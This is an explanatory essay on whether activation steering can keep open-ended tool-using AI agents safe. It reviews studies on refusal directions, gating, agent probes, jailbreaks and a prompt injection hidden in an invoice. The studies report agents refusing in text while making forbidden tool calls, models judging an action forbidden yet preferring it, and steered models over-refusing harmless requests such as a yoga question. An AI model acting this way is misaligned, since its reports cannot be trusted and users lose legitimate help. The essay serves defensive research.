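# Can Task-Specific Steering Scale to Open-Ended AI Agents?

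## What it means to steer an agent while it runs

Activation steering changes what a language model does without retraining it or rewording its instructions. While the model runs, software adds a fixed list of numbers to the numbers passing through one or more of its layers. This makes a chosen behaviour more likely, such as refusing a request or asking before acting. To find the numbers to add, someone has to collect examples of the behaviour they want and the behaviour they don't, run the model on both, and compare the numbers its layers produce.

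That is manageable when the model has one known job. It is harder with an agent, a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as tool calls and reading their results. Suppose an office agent handles a company's mail, calendar and shared files, and sometimes sends messages the user only wanted drafted. Its developers gather examples of it sending drafts and of it leaving them unsent, and use these to steer it toward leaving them unsent. Then the finance department connects an invoicing service, which gives the agent a tool that pays bills. Nobody has examples of the agent paying a bill it should not have paid. The developers can hope that the correction for email also covers payments, or they can withhold the tool until someone writes examples for it.

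### The agent loop

Anthropic describes the loop in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a software kit for running its Claude models as agents. The model starts with a context made up of the user's prompt, standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. It then produces text, a request to call one or more tools, or both. The surrounding software runs the tools and adds their results to the context, and the model runs again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. A quick question might take two or three turns, and a large job can involve dozens of tool calls.

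The office agent, asked to "sort out the overdue invoices", might search the mailbox, open an attachment and look up the supplier before calling the payment tool. Its context carries over between turns, so by then it also includes everything the earlier calls returned. Steering has to influence the agent's choice of the payment call, at a turn nobody could have predicted.

### From examples to a direction

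The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer computes something and combines it with the layer's input. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the paper studies, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Steering relies on the observation that some behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations, and that moving an activation along one of these directions makes the corresponding behaviour more or less likely.

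The standard recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Run the model on the wanted examples, record the activation at a chosen layer and position, and average. Do the same for the unwanted examples. Then subtract:

v = (mean activation on wanted examples) − (mean activation on unwanted examples)

During a run, the software replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

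Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and the wanted examples average (3, 1) while the unwanted ones average (1, 0). Then v = (2, 1). During a run the model produces the activation (1.2, 0.2), close to the unwanted average. With α = 0.5 the software adds (1, 0.5), which moves the activation to (2.2, 0.7), a little past the halfway point between the two averages. The later layers compute from the new value as if the earlier layers had produced it. The model's weights don't change, and setting α to zero restores the original behaviour.

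The recipe dates from 2023. According to *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), Turner and colleagues that year took the difference between a single pair of prompts and added it to the first token position in GPT-2-XL, an older and much smaller model, with results that varied by behaviour. *Steering Llama 2* averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise and tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, June 2024) computed one direction per model from harmful and harmless instructions, in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal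 in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. The mean difference remains a standard baseline, and *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, includes it among the methods it compares.

The formula does not specify where to measure activations or where to add the vector. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for every layer and every token position after the instruction, kept the one that did best on validation examples, and added it at a single layer across all positions. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs only at positions after the user's prompt. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for steering models that call tools, adds a vector only once, at the last token of the prompt. An agent's developers have to make these choices for a context that grows with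 every turn.

### What the examples have to contain

A contrastive pair consists of two matched examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and one not. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiple-choice question twice with a different answer letter at the end, so the two versions differed by a single token. Whatever the two examples share largely cancels in the subtraction, but poorly matched examples put other differences into the vector. If all the wanted examples were about email and all the unwanted ones about invoices, v would point partly from invoices to email, and adding it would change the agent's topic as well as its behaviour. For tool use, Cai and colleagues built pairs that share the user's request and the list of tools and differ only in the response: calling a tool, asking for a missing detail, declining because no tool fits, or answering directly.

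The desired half of a pair is harder to write for an agent than for a chatbot, where a stock refusal is often enough. An agent needs a safe-action reference, a worked example of what it should do instead of the unsafe action. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate phones, annotates a safe and an unsafe action at each critical moment. Sending a drafted message counts as acceptable if the user asked the agent to send it, but not if the user asked only for a draft, so the same tool call can belong in either half of a pair. *AURA-Eval* (2026) includes scenarios in which the agent can fulfil the request safely and should not refuse merely because some risk is present, and it supplies reviewed sketches of the safe action for them. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which trains agents on references of this kind, requires the safe action to be one the agent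 can execute, so even a refusal is written as a valid command that ends the task.

For the payment tool, a reference might have the agent open the invoice, compare it with the purchase order and ask the user to confirm the amount. Whoever writes the reference must know what the invoicing service can do and what the company allows.

### Reading a property and changing a behaviour

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. In the two-dimensional example, a crude probe can score an activation by its dot product with v. The wanted average scores 7 and the unwanted average 2, so the probe's threshold can be set at the midpoint, 4.5. The activation from the run scores 2.6, on the unwanted side. After steering it scores 5.1, above the threshold. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad,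 Yang and Chou, 2026) uses the same direction to read and to steer, with v scaled to length one. The dot product measures how strongly a feature is present, and adding along v moves that strength toward a target.

A probe's ability to read something from a model's activations does not show that steering along a direction can change it. Wang and colleagues trained probes to tell requests that need a tool from requests that don't. The probes reached an AUC above 0.99 (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). Although this information was in its activations, the model failed to call the tool in over 80 percent of the cases that needed one.

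In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated judgment from action more carefully, in three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. They presented each scenario once as a question, whether to allow or block an action, and once as a choice among tool calls. A probe trained on activations from the question still separated safe from unsafe cases when applied to activations from the choice, with a best AUC between 0.76 and 0.88 depending on the model. But when they steered the models, a direction that reliably moved the verdict toward "block" had only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as much effect on tool choice as a direction of matched strength derived from tool choice. Their directions came from gradients instead of averages, and they measured the model's relative preference for the forbidden call, not how often it made the call. Still, given a gap this large, a direction derived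 from examples of the office agent's model *judging* a payment to be improper may do very little to stop the payment.

### Strength and gates

Steering has no visible effect if α is too small and damages the output if α is too large. With α = 3, the example activation would land at (7.2, 3.2), far beyond either average, and the later layers would receive an input unlike anything in the examples. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers reduced the quality of open-ended text, so they restricted the range. At the extreme, the model repeats itself in a loop or stops mid-sentence. In an agent, the damaged output may be a tool call that the surrounding software cannot parse.

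Even a well-chosen strength does harm where no steering was needed, as the yoga refusal shows. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, regard this trade-off as severe enough to rule out plain steering in real deployments. They sort the earlier remedies into two families, one that refines the vector and then applies it to everything, and one that applies the vector only to inputs that look malicious. The second family needs a gate, a rule that decides whether to intervene at all:

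h′ = h + g(h)αv

In the simplest case, the gate g(h) is either 1 or 0. Lee and colleagues compute a second vector from examples of a condition, such as hate speech or requests for legal advice, and typically set the gate to 1 when the activation's similarity to that vector passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues use a gate with three settings. It adds the direction when a probe predicts with high confidence that the request needs a tool, subtracts it when the probe predicts with high confidence that it doesn't, and leaves the activation unchanged otherwise.

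A gate leaves ordinary inputs unsteered, but it has to be trained on examples too. If its probe was trained only on email, nobody knows how it will score a payment. If the gate doesn't open, even a good steering direction has no effect.

### Three levels of tailoring

The arithmetic is the same whatever examples go into the averages. Tailoring is a matter of how narrowly the developers draw them.

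| Level | Where the examples come from | In the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Per task | One job, with its own goal and rules | Paying approved supplier invoices at the end of the month |
| Per tool or domain | Many jobs that use one tool, or one family of tools | Any use of the payment tool, or of finance tools |
| General | Harmful and harmless requests of many kinds | One refusal or harm direction for mail, files and payments alike |

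The single refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is at the general level. Wang and colleagues combine levels. They compute a global vector from all their examples, and separate vectors for code, mathematics, search and translation by averaging only over examples from each domain. A small classifier, called a router, picks the domain vector for each input, and the software adds the global vector to it with its own weight.

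Narrow examples match their intended situation more closely, but they are less likely to be available for a new one. When the payment tool is first added, the developers already have a general direction, but they have nothing at the other two levels unless they kept examples from an earlier finance tool.

### Why open-ended deployment is the hard case

In open-ended deployment, nobody can list in advance all the tasks, tools and contexts an agent will encounter. The tools alone are too numerous to list. Agents increasingly reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside software. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found 124,267 distinct servers across 17 marketplaces, extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications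 from their code, and sorted the tools into 58,915 capabilities.

Many of these tools duplicate one another. Eighteen of them send a message through Gmail, under different names and with different input formats. 98.5 percent of tools have at least one alternative that does the same job, which suggests that developers could often reuse steering examples from a similar tool. The grouping is imperfect, though. In a sample check, 85 percent of the tools paired under the same capability were comparable. Nearly a quarter of the capabilities have only one tool, so developers working with those tools would have no similar tool to take examples from.

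Tools can also appear in the middle of a job. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes agents that start with little more than a search function and load tool definitions when a task needs them. One example is an operations coordinator connected to services such as Slack and GitHub, company databases and dozens of MCP servers. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server can notify a connected program that its list of tools has changed, and the program then fetches the new list. The invoicing service could therefore add its payment function between the office agent's fifth and sixth steps.

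The right action can change from one turn to the next. In some cases that Cai and colleagues test, no available tool can satisfy the request, so the agent should decline. They then supply the missing tool, and the agent should call it. Steering the agent toward declining, which was correct on the earlier turn, would now be wrong.

A similar problem arises with familiar tools. The developers of the office agent prepared examples for email, presumably short ones with a request and a draft. But in use, the agent may have to decide whether to send an email forty calls into a session about invoices, with supplier records and payment histories filling the context, which is unlike any of their examples.

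## The case for one general refusal or harm direction

When the invoicing service is added, the office agent's developers have only their general direction to rely on. The case for relying on it starts with how models learn. Training text describes many forms of fraud, theft and sabotage, and safety training teaches a model to refuse to help with any of them. An efficient way for the model to learn this would be to form a single representation of what they have in common. If models do this, a fraudulent payment through an unfamiliar tool will shift the activations in much the same way as a fraudulent email, and a direction fitted once per model will cover tasks nobody foresaw.

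Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction, which made a general refusal or harm direction plausible for chat. For an agent, this shared direction also has to be present when the model is about to act.

### The harm signal when tools are present

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, looked for a general refusal direction in eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They presented harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with tools that could carry it out, both as ordinary conversation and as tasks with tools. The models refused much less often with tools. Llama 3.1 8B declined 94.1 percent of the requests in conversation and 9.6 percent when told to act on them with tools. Gemma 4 12B's refusal rate changed the least, falling from 93.5 to 78.0 percent. Showing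 the models the tool definitions lowered refusal in all eight, even when they were still asked to reply in plain language.

Yet the harmfulness of a request remained easy to read from the activations in both settings, and what identified it in one setting also identified it in the other. With tools present, though, the harm signal had to be much stronger before a model refused. These results are the strongest evidence for a shared signature, and they make steering look like the natural remedy, since adding to the signal could lift it over the higher threshold. However, the signal comes from partly different neurons in each setting. In the seven models that could be compared, disabling the neurons that contributed most to the signal in one setting weakened it there more than disabling the other setting's neurons did.

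In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal direction computed from chat prompts alone could predict unsafe tool calls. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, gave models tools such as one that starts a wire transfer, and used fixed rules to flag unsafe calls, such as a call with the approval field left empty. Depending on the model, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once tools were available. They computed a refusal direction for each of five models, and in every model a low reading along that direction predicted unsafe tool calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

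The direction worked less well for controlling the model's behavior. Restoring the reading to its value in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call at all rather than a safe one. Adding more of the direction nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed legitimate tool use or degraded the output. The directions themselves may have been part of the problem. Gupta and colleagues chose each model's layer by the size of the difference in means, and only one of the five directions passed the check that Arditi and colleagues use to rule out side effects on harmless prompts.

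*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also gives evidence for a general direction. Removing one direction changed whether four models made tool calls, even for behaviours not used to find it. But the effect also appeared on requests whose harmful operation had been made harmless, so the direction was not specific to harm. Steering an office agent this way might reduce fraudulent payments by reducing all payments, including legitimate ones.

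### Sparing the harmless inputs

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, is an attempt to get the refusals without that damage. In place of a fixed vector, it computes the vector to add from the activation itself:

h′ = h + αΔh

Here Δ is a matrix learned once for each steered layer. The product Δh should be close to the refusal direction r for malicious prompts and close to zero for benign prompts, so that steering barely changes benign activations at any reasonable strength.

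To get the zero, Sheng and colleagues record the activations of many benign prompts and stack them as the columns of a matrix H_b. They need ΔH_b = 0, which means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every benign activation. The vectors with that property form the null space of H_b. They therefore write Δ = Δ̃P, where P is a projection that removes the part of an activation that lies in the span of the benign activations. P equals ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. H_bH_bᵀ stays the same size however many benign prompts they use. They then fit Δ̃ by regularised least squares so that Δ̃P maps the activations of malicious prompts to r. This fit has a closed-form solution and doesn't require retraining the model.

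Suppose, in two dimensions, that the benign activations are (3, 0) and (5, 0). They span the horizontal axis, so P sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. A malicious prompt produces (4, 2), which P reduces to (0, 2), and the regression learns to map (0, 2) to a refusal direction of, say, (−1, 1). With α = 1, the steered activation is (3, 3). A new benign prompt at (6, 0) becomes (0, 0) under P, so steering doesn't change it. An activation at (4, 0.2) is steered a tenth as far as (4, 2). Unlike an ordinary gate, this method has no threshold, and the steering grows with the part of the activation outside the span of the benign examples.

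Real activations have some component in nearly every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero and accept that steering will move benign activations slightly. They tested three chat models on 100 harmful questions using seven kinds of jailbreak, which are disguises that get a model to answer a harmful request. They measured utility as the average score on four benchmarks of ordinary ability, including mathematics and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

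| Model | Attacks refused, unsteered | With r added to every input | With AlphaSteer | Utility, unsteered | With r added to every input | With AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

Steering with the raw direction stops practically every attack but ruins the model's utility. AlphaSteer stops slightly fewer attacks and keeps nearly all the utility. Its weakest result is on Llama, where it stopped 63 percent of attacks written in cipher. In the same tests, the threshold gate of Lee and colleagues reduced all three models' scores to zero on both mathematics benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues think the gate misclassified the mathematics problems as malicious prompts.

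AlphaSteer could fail in a similar way. Its constraint protects inputs that resemble the benign sample. An activation from deep inside a payment session may have a large component that the sample never covered, and the constraint doesn't stop Δ from turning some of that component into refusal. Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on chat, not on agents, and left reasoning models and larger models to future work. Developers could address the gap with fairly little effort by adding ordinary payment sessions to H_b, since these are much easier to collect than examples of the agent paying bills it shouldn't.

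### From text to images

Tool outputs are still text, but *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) applied refusal directions computed from text alone to models that also accept images. In most layers, the steered models refused to describe unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the directions carried over. But at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the steered model also refused 96.4 percent of the safe images.

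The cause was a component that all images share and that happens to point toward refusal. D'Incà and colleagues estimated it by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it. After this re-centring, unsafe images fell on the refusal side and safe ones on the other. Their full method, MARS, steers only when the re-centred activation is on the refusal side. It sets the steering strength by the distance to the nearest average of the text examples, and it chooses the layer without using any harmful images.

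On Qwen3-VL 8B, MARS raised refusal of unsafe images from 14.2 to 78.5 percent, while refusal of safe ones rose from 0.1 to 2.2 percent. Refusal of unsafe images rose least on Gemma 3, from 18.2 to 43.3 percent. Re-centring was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 8B refused 99.2 percent of safe images. The directions also raised refusal of harmful requests built around videos, from 28.8 to 88.2 percent on Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent on InternVL 3.5. Four of the five models kept their scores on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions about images, but Qwen3.5 9B fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent.

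This supports the general view, provided the direction can be recalibrated for new kinds of input. The direction still worked on a new kind of input, but the zero point of its scale shifted, and correcting that required neutral samples of the new input but no harmful ones. Tools may cause a similar shift. Gupta and colleagues found that readings along the refusal direction dropped in four of their five models when tools were present. It is an open question whether subtracting an average over ordinary tool sessions would correct this, since D'Incà and colleagues worked only with images and video.

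### One probe for every step of a command-line agent

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test on agents. At each step, the agents write some reasoning and a shell command to run on a Linux computer. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark has 96 benign tasks and 98 malicious ones, including gaining administrator rights, installing hidden access and stealing data.

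Luo and colleagues labelled a step harmful if it directly carried out or planted an attack. They labelled every step of a benign task harmless, along with any refusal in a malicious task. To keep the probes from just learning what dangerous commands look like, they added benign steps that resemble malicious ones in form. For each model, they trained one linear probe on activations from a single middle layer, taken at the last token before each action, and used that probe at every step of every task. They trained on 60% of the tasks and tested on the other 40%.

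The probes classified 99.2 percent of test steps correctly on Llama, 97.5 percent on Qwen and 95.4 percent on Gemma. The best text-based detector for each model, either a large language model judge or a dedicated safety classifier, scored 96.2, 94.9 and 89.5 percent respectively. Gemma's figure is the least informative, because only 14 of its 86 test steps were harmful and a detector that labeled every step harmless would have scored 84 percent.

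The probes may be partly detecting a malicious request rather than the danger of the step itself. The context always includes the original task, and the only harmless steps from malicious tasks in the training data were refusals. A probe that partly detected the request would do well on both this test and a second one, in which the probes flagged nearly all the steps that came just before a harmful one (12 of 13 on Llama and 30 of 31 on Qwen). Luo and colleagues treat the second result as preliminary evidence that activations anticipate harm, but it could equally come from the request in the context.

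To build the steering vector, Luo and colleagues rank the dimensions of the activation by how much the probe's weights for "harmful" and "benign" differ, and take the top ten. The vector has a one in each of these dimensions and a zero everywhere else. When the probe predicts "harmful", they add a multiple of the vector at every input token, at the layer the probe reads. This changes all ten dimensions by the same amount, so it is a single general direction in the sense used here, although they describe it as intervening in a ten-dimensional subspace.

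They compared it with two alternatives on the first harmful step of each malicious test task. RepE is a generic way of computing directions from contrasting prompts, and the self-reminder is an instruction to behave responsibly. Attack success, judged by GPT-4o, is the share of steps at which the agent goes ahead instead of refusing or showing awareness of the danger. Collapse is the share of outputs that end in a repetition loop or break off mid-sentence.

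| | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Collapse | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | Collapse | Gemma 2 9B: attack success | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.8% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 4.4% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| RepE | 42.9% | 13.0% | 73.9% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Self-reminder | 47.6% | 2.4% | 82.6% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Agent MechSuits | 16.7% | 28.3% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

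These reductions are large, and runs with five random seeds gave similar ones, but the samples are small. The attack percentages are consistent with test sets of 42, 23 and 14 steps, which would make Qwen's 4.4 percent a single successful attack. More than a quarter of the steered outputs on Llama were broken. The damage was milder on benign tasks, where agents with both detection and steering switched on still completed 91 to 96 percent of the tasks they had completed without either.

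The comparison with RepE is hard to interpret because Agent MechSuits uses more than a steering direction. At each flagged step, a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searches for the steering strength. The agent writes a candidate action at each strength tried, DeepSeek scores it for safety and usefulness, and the software keeps the best candidate. A search takes about eight rounds on average. Luo and colleagues describe this search as part of their method, not of RepE.

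In the control experiments, which ran the same search with a random direction, attack success still fell to 40.0 percent on Llama and 30.4 percent on Qwen. That is slightly better than RepE on Llama and far better on Qwen. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from disturbing the agent several times and letting a strong judge pick the result, and a judge that good could also block the command directly.

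The choice of direction still has some effect. With ten random dimensions, attack success was 26.2 percent on Llama and 26.1 percent on Qwen, compared with 16.7 and 4.4 percent with the probe's ten. On Qwen, the probe's advantage also held with five and fifteen dimensions. On Llama, however, attack success rose to 64.3 percent with five and 59.5 percent with fifteen, much worse than random. If a direction works only at one setting, developers can't fit it once and assume it will keep working.

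### When the attack comes from the environment

In all those tasks, the user asked for something harmful. Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which the user's task is harmless but the attack is in something the agent reads. For the office agent, an invoice might contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account.

The Qwen agent's probe did not fire reliably on these cases. Luo and colleagues then applied the steering by hand at the step where the injected text entered the context. Attack success dropped from 86.7 to 6.7 percent, with no collapse. The steered agent ignored the injected instruction, refused it or went back to the user's task.

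This supports half of the general view. The direction worked on a type of attack that was not used to build it, but the probe that was supposed to trigger the steering did not detect the attack. In deployment, nobody would be there to apply the steering by hand, and leaving it on at every step could disrupt harmless work. The figures are consistent with a sample of only 15 cases. The random-direction controls also cover only the direct malicious tasks, so it is unknown how much of the drop is due to this particular direction.

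### More than one kind of refusal

The main objection to a general direction is that refusal covers several different behaviors. A model may decline because a request is dangerous, because it lacks information, or because it has no way to do what the user wants. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed separate directions for eleven such categories in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some nearly coincide, such as those for hate speech and for help with crimes, which have a cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). But the directions for general safety refusals and for responses to incomplete requests have a similarity of only 0.13.

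Steering along the different directions nevertheless had much the same effect on refusal rates. The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 98 percent of the harmful prompts and at least 88 percent of the benign ones. The manner of refusing differed. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

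The paper explains this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. Of 16,384 features per layer, between 421 and 591 were among the top thousand for all eleven categories. The directions combine these shared features with others of their own.

The objection is right about the geometry, but a weaker form of the general view still holds. There is a common control for refusal, but in this test it made the models refuse benign requests about as readily as harmful ones, so accuracy stayed close to the initial 50 percent. Using this control therefore requires a separate way to determine when to apply it.

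In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal, meaning that adding them reliably causes it and removing them reliably suppresses it. They tried one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, but even five could not control what they call refusal in general contexts, such as declining to explain nuclear fission because an instruction says to refuse everything. Removing five directions barely reduced these general refusals on Llama, and on Qwen it damaged the model's coherence. Directions from safety refusals also did little to suppress general refusals.

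Part of this gap may come from the examples used to build the directions. The safety directions contrast harmful with harmless *requests*, while the others contrast refusing with helpful *answers* to the same harmless request. Also, most of the failures were in removing refusal, whereas an agent's developers usually want to add it. The distinction still matters for agents, because much of what the office agent should hold back from isn't harmful in the way a request to bully a child is. Sending a draft too early or paying a genuine invoice before anyone has approved it breaks a local rule, and there is little reason to expect a direction built from hate speech and crime to detect that.

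### How far "general" reaches

Agent MechSuits shows that one direction can work on tasks that weren't used to build it. But its training and test tasks come from the same three collections, and the agent always has the same system prompt and acts only through shell commands. A shell allows a wider range of actions than most single tools, but the models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues note that the models often attempt an entire attack in one command, so the tests include little of the long, drifting sessions that make open-ended work hard.

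These experiments have established generality only across tasks for one kind of agent. None of them fits a direction on command-line work and then applies it to payments. The nearest evidence on moving between settings is mixed, even on whether reading a direction or steering with it transfers better. In the move from chat to tools, the refusal reading still predicted unsafe calls but steering was clumsy, and Chen and colleagues found that directions taken from a model's judgments barely affected its actions. In the move from direct requests to injected ones, steering worked and the probe failed. Developers who connect the invoicing service with only a general direction would have to test both reading and steering on payments before trusting either.

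## The case for controls built for each tool

The case for building a control for each tool is that changing how an agent judges an action might not change what it does. The office agent's developers might strengthen a general direction until the agent rates every unapproved payment as improper, yet find that it still makes the payment. This could happen if the model uses one set of internal variables to evaluate an action and another to pick its next tool call, because changing the first set would have little effect on the second. Developers would then have to build the control from examples of the agent choosing tool calls, and apply it where the agent makes those choices. Because paying a bill and sending an email are different choices, each tool would need its own control.

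Larger models also sometimes refuse a request in text while carrying it out with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with tools for fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. All six models made forbidden tool calls in some runs while refusing in their text. One replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, yet it called tools with forbidden settings to query clinical data and export a document. This happened in 219 runs even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool.

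Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's last message, after its tool calls had finished, so some of these refusals may have arisen only after the calls were made. Outputs alone can't show whether a model had already classified a call as improper when it made it. Checking that requires examining the activations, which Rodríguez and colleagues found begin to shift as soon as the prompt lists tools, before any instruction to call them.

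### One scenario, asked two ways

*Says Block, Still Acts*, from September 2026, is the closest study of the gap. Chen and colleagues built a simulated workspace in which a model receives a task, some facts and a set of tools. They wrote 240 scenarios in twelve families, four each for code repositories, data, and access rights. Each family depends on one kind of rule, such as whether a reviewer has signed off, whether a person has consented, or whether the recipient is authorized to see the data.

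Each scenario has four versions, depending on whether policy allows the target call and whether the call would work. The main tests use the version in which the call would work but policy forbids it, so a broken tool can't explain why a model avoids the call.

In the judgment interface, the model answers ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the action interface, it picks a tool call. In all 60 scenarios held back for the main test, Gemma 3 27B correctly judged the call forbidden but still preferred it. Mistral Small 3.2 did this in 35 of them and Qwen3 32B in 16.

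To measure how far steering moves each answer, Chen and colleagues define two margins. The judgment margin is

m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

and the action margin is

m_A = s(target call) − log Σ exp s(alternative call)

where s is the log-probability of a call divided by its length in tokens, and the sum runs over the alternatives. Lower is safer for both. Suppose the forbidden call scores −0.4 and two alternatives score −1.2 and −1.6. The alternatives combine to −0.69, so m_A is 0.29.

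### Directions from gradients

Instead of subtracting averages, Chen and colleagues used gradients. The gradient of a margin with respect to an activation lists how fast the margin would change with each number in the activation. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the margin faster than a step of the same length in any other direction. For each training scenario they computed the gradient, reversed it and scaled it to length one. They then averaged over the scenarios with the same target tool:

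d_J = average of −∇m_J / ‖∇m_J‖

d_A = average of −∇m_A / ‖∇m_A‖

The judgment direction d_J comes from the judgment interface, and the action direction d_A comes from the action interface. This method doesn't need a recording of the agent behaving well, but someone still has to write the scenarios, know which call is forbidden, and list plausible alternatives.

Chen and colleagues trained the directions on nine families (180 scenarios), froze them, and tested them on the other three families (60 scenarios). They added each direction once, at the last token of the prompt, with matched lengths. The table gives the average shifts, where positive numbers mean safer.

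| Model | Judgment direction: effect on verdict | Judgment direction: effect on action | Action direction: effect on action | Judgment direction's effect on action, relative to the action direction's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.66 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6.52 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The percentages compare the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs, so they make the judgment direction look better in Gemma than it was. It moved Gemma's verdict very far toward BLOCK but moved the action very slightly toward the forbidden call. The percentage stayed below 11 in all three models at every strength tested, up to twice the strength used in the table.

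### When the judgment comes first

An agent that reasons before it acts does both in one text, so testing judgment and action in separate prompts could exaggerate the gap between them. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a test with a line for the safety judgment followed by a line for the final action. They steered just before the judgment, filled it in as BLOCK in every run, and then measured the action margin.

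Steering moved the models' own leaning toward BLOCK by 4.2 in Qwen, 18.7 in Gemma and 6.0 in Mistral. It moved the action margin later in the same text by about 0.001 or less, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a random direction of the same length. Adding the action direction at the action line moved that margin by 0.044 in Qwen, 0.212 in Gemma and 0.094 in Mistral.

Writing BLOCK in every run isolates the hidden state, but it also prevents the model from reading its own verdict, which is the most obvious way for its judgment to affect its action. Two further experiments suggest that reading the verdict matters a great deal. In one, Chen and colleagues took a scenario in which policy forbids the call and replaced the activation at the judgment position with the one from the matching scenario in which policy allows it, or did the reverse. In Mistral, 10 of the 120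 swaps flipped the verdict. When the new verdict was written into the text, the action margin for these swaps moved by 0.135 in the corresponding direction. The swaps that didn't change the verdict moved the margin by less than 0.001.

In the other experiment, they wrote the verdict into the action prompt themselves. Changing the word from ALLOW to BLOCK made the action margin safer by 0.152 in Mistral, 0.132 in Qwen and 0.099 in Gemma. Those shifts are larger than the ones the action directions produced in the main test. The comparison favors the written verdict, since it measures BLOCK against ALLOW, while the steering results measure a direction against no steering. The result still seriously weakens the claim that control *must* be built where the action is chosen. Writing a verdict into the prompt controls the model's actions well and needs no gradients, even though changing its hidden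 verdict works poorly.

### How much judgment and action share

A single average direction could miss variables that both computations use. For each tool, Chen and colleagues took the sixteen directions that best summarise the judgment gradients and the sixteen that best summarise the action gradients. This time they trained on six families and held out six. They scored the overlap between the two subspaces from 0 percent (perpendicular) to 100 percent (identical). At the layers they highlight, the overlap was 2.5 percent in Qwen, 3.3 percent in Gemma and 0.9 percent in Mistral, compared with 0.3 percent for random subspaces.

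Noisy estimates would also produce low overlap, so they split the training scenarios in half and computed each subspace once from each half. The two judgment estimates overlapped by 47 to 53 percent and the two action estimates by 42 to 55 percent. These estimates are imprecise, but noise on that scale can't explain an overlap of a few percent.

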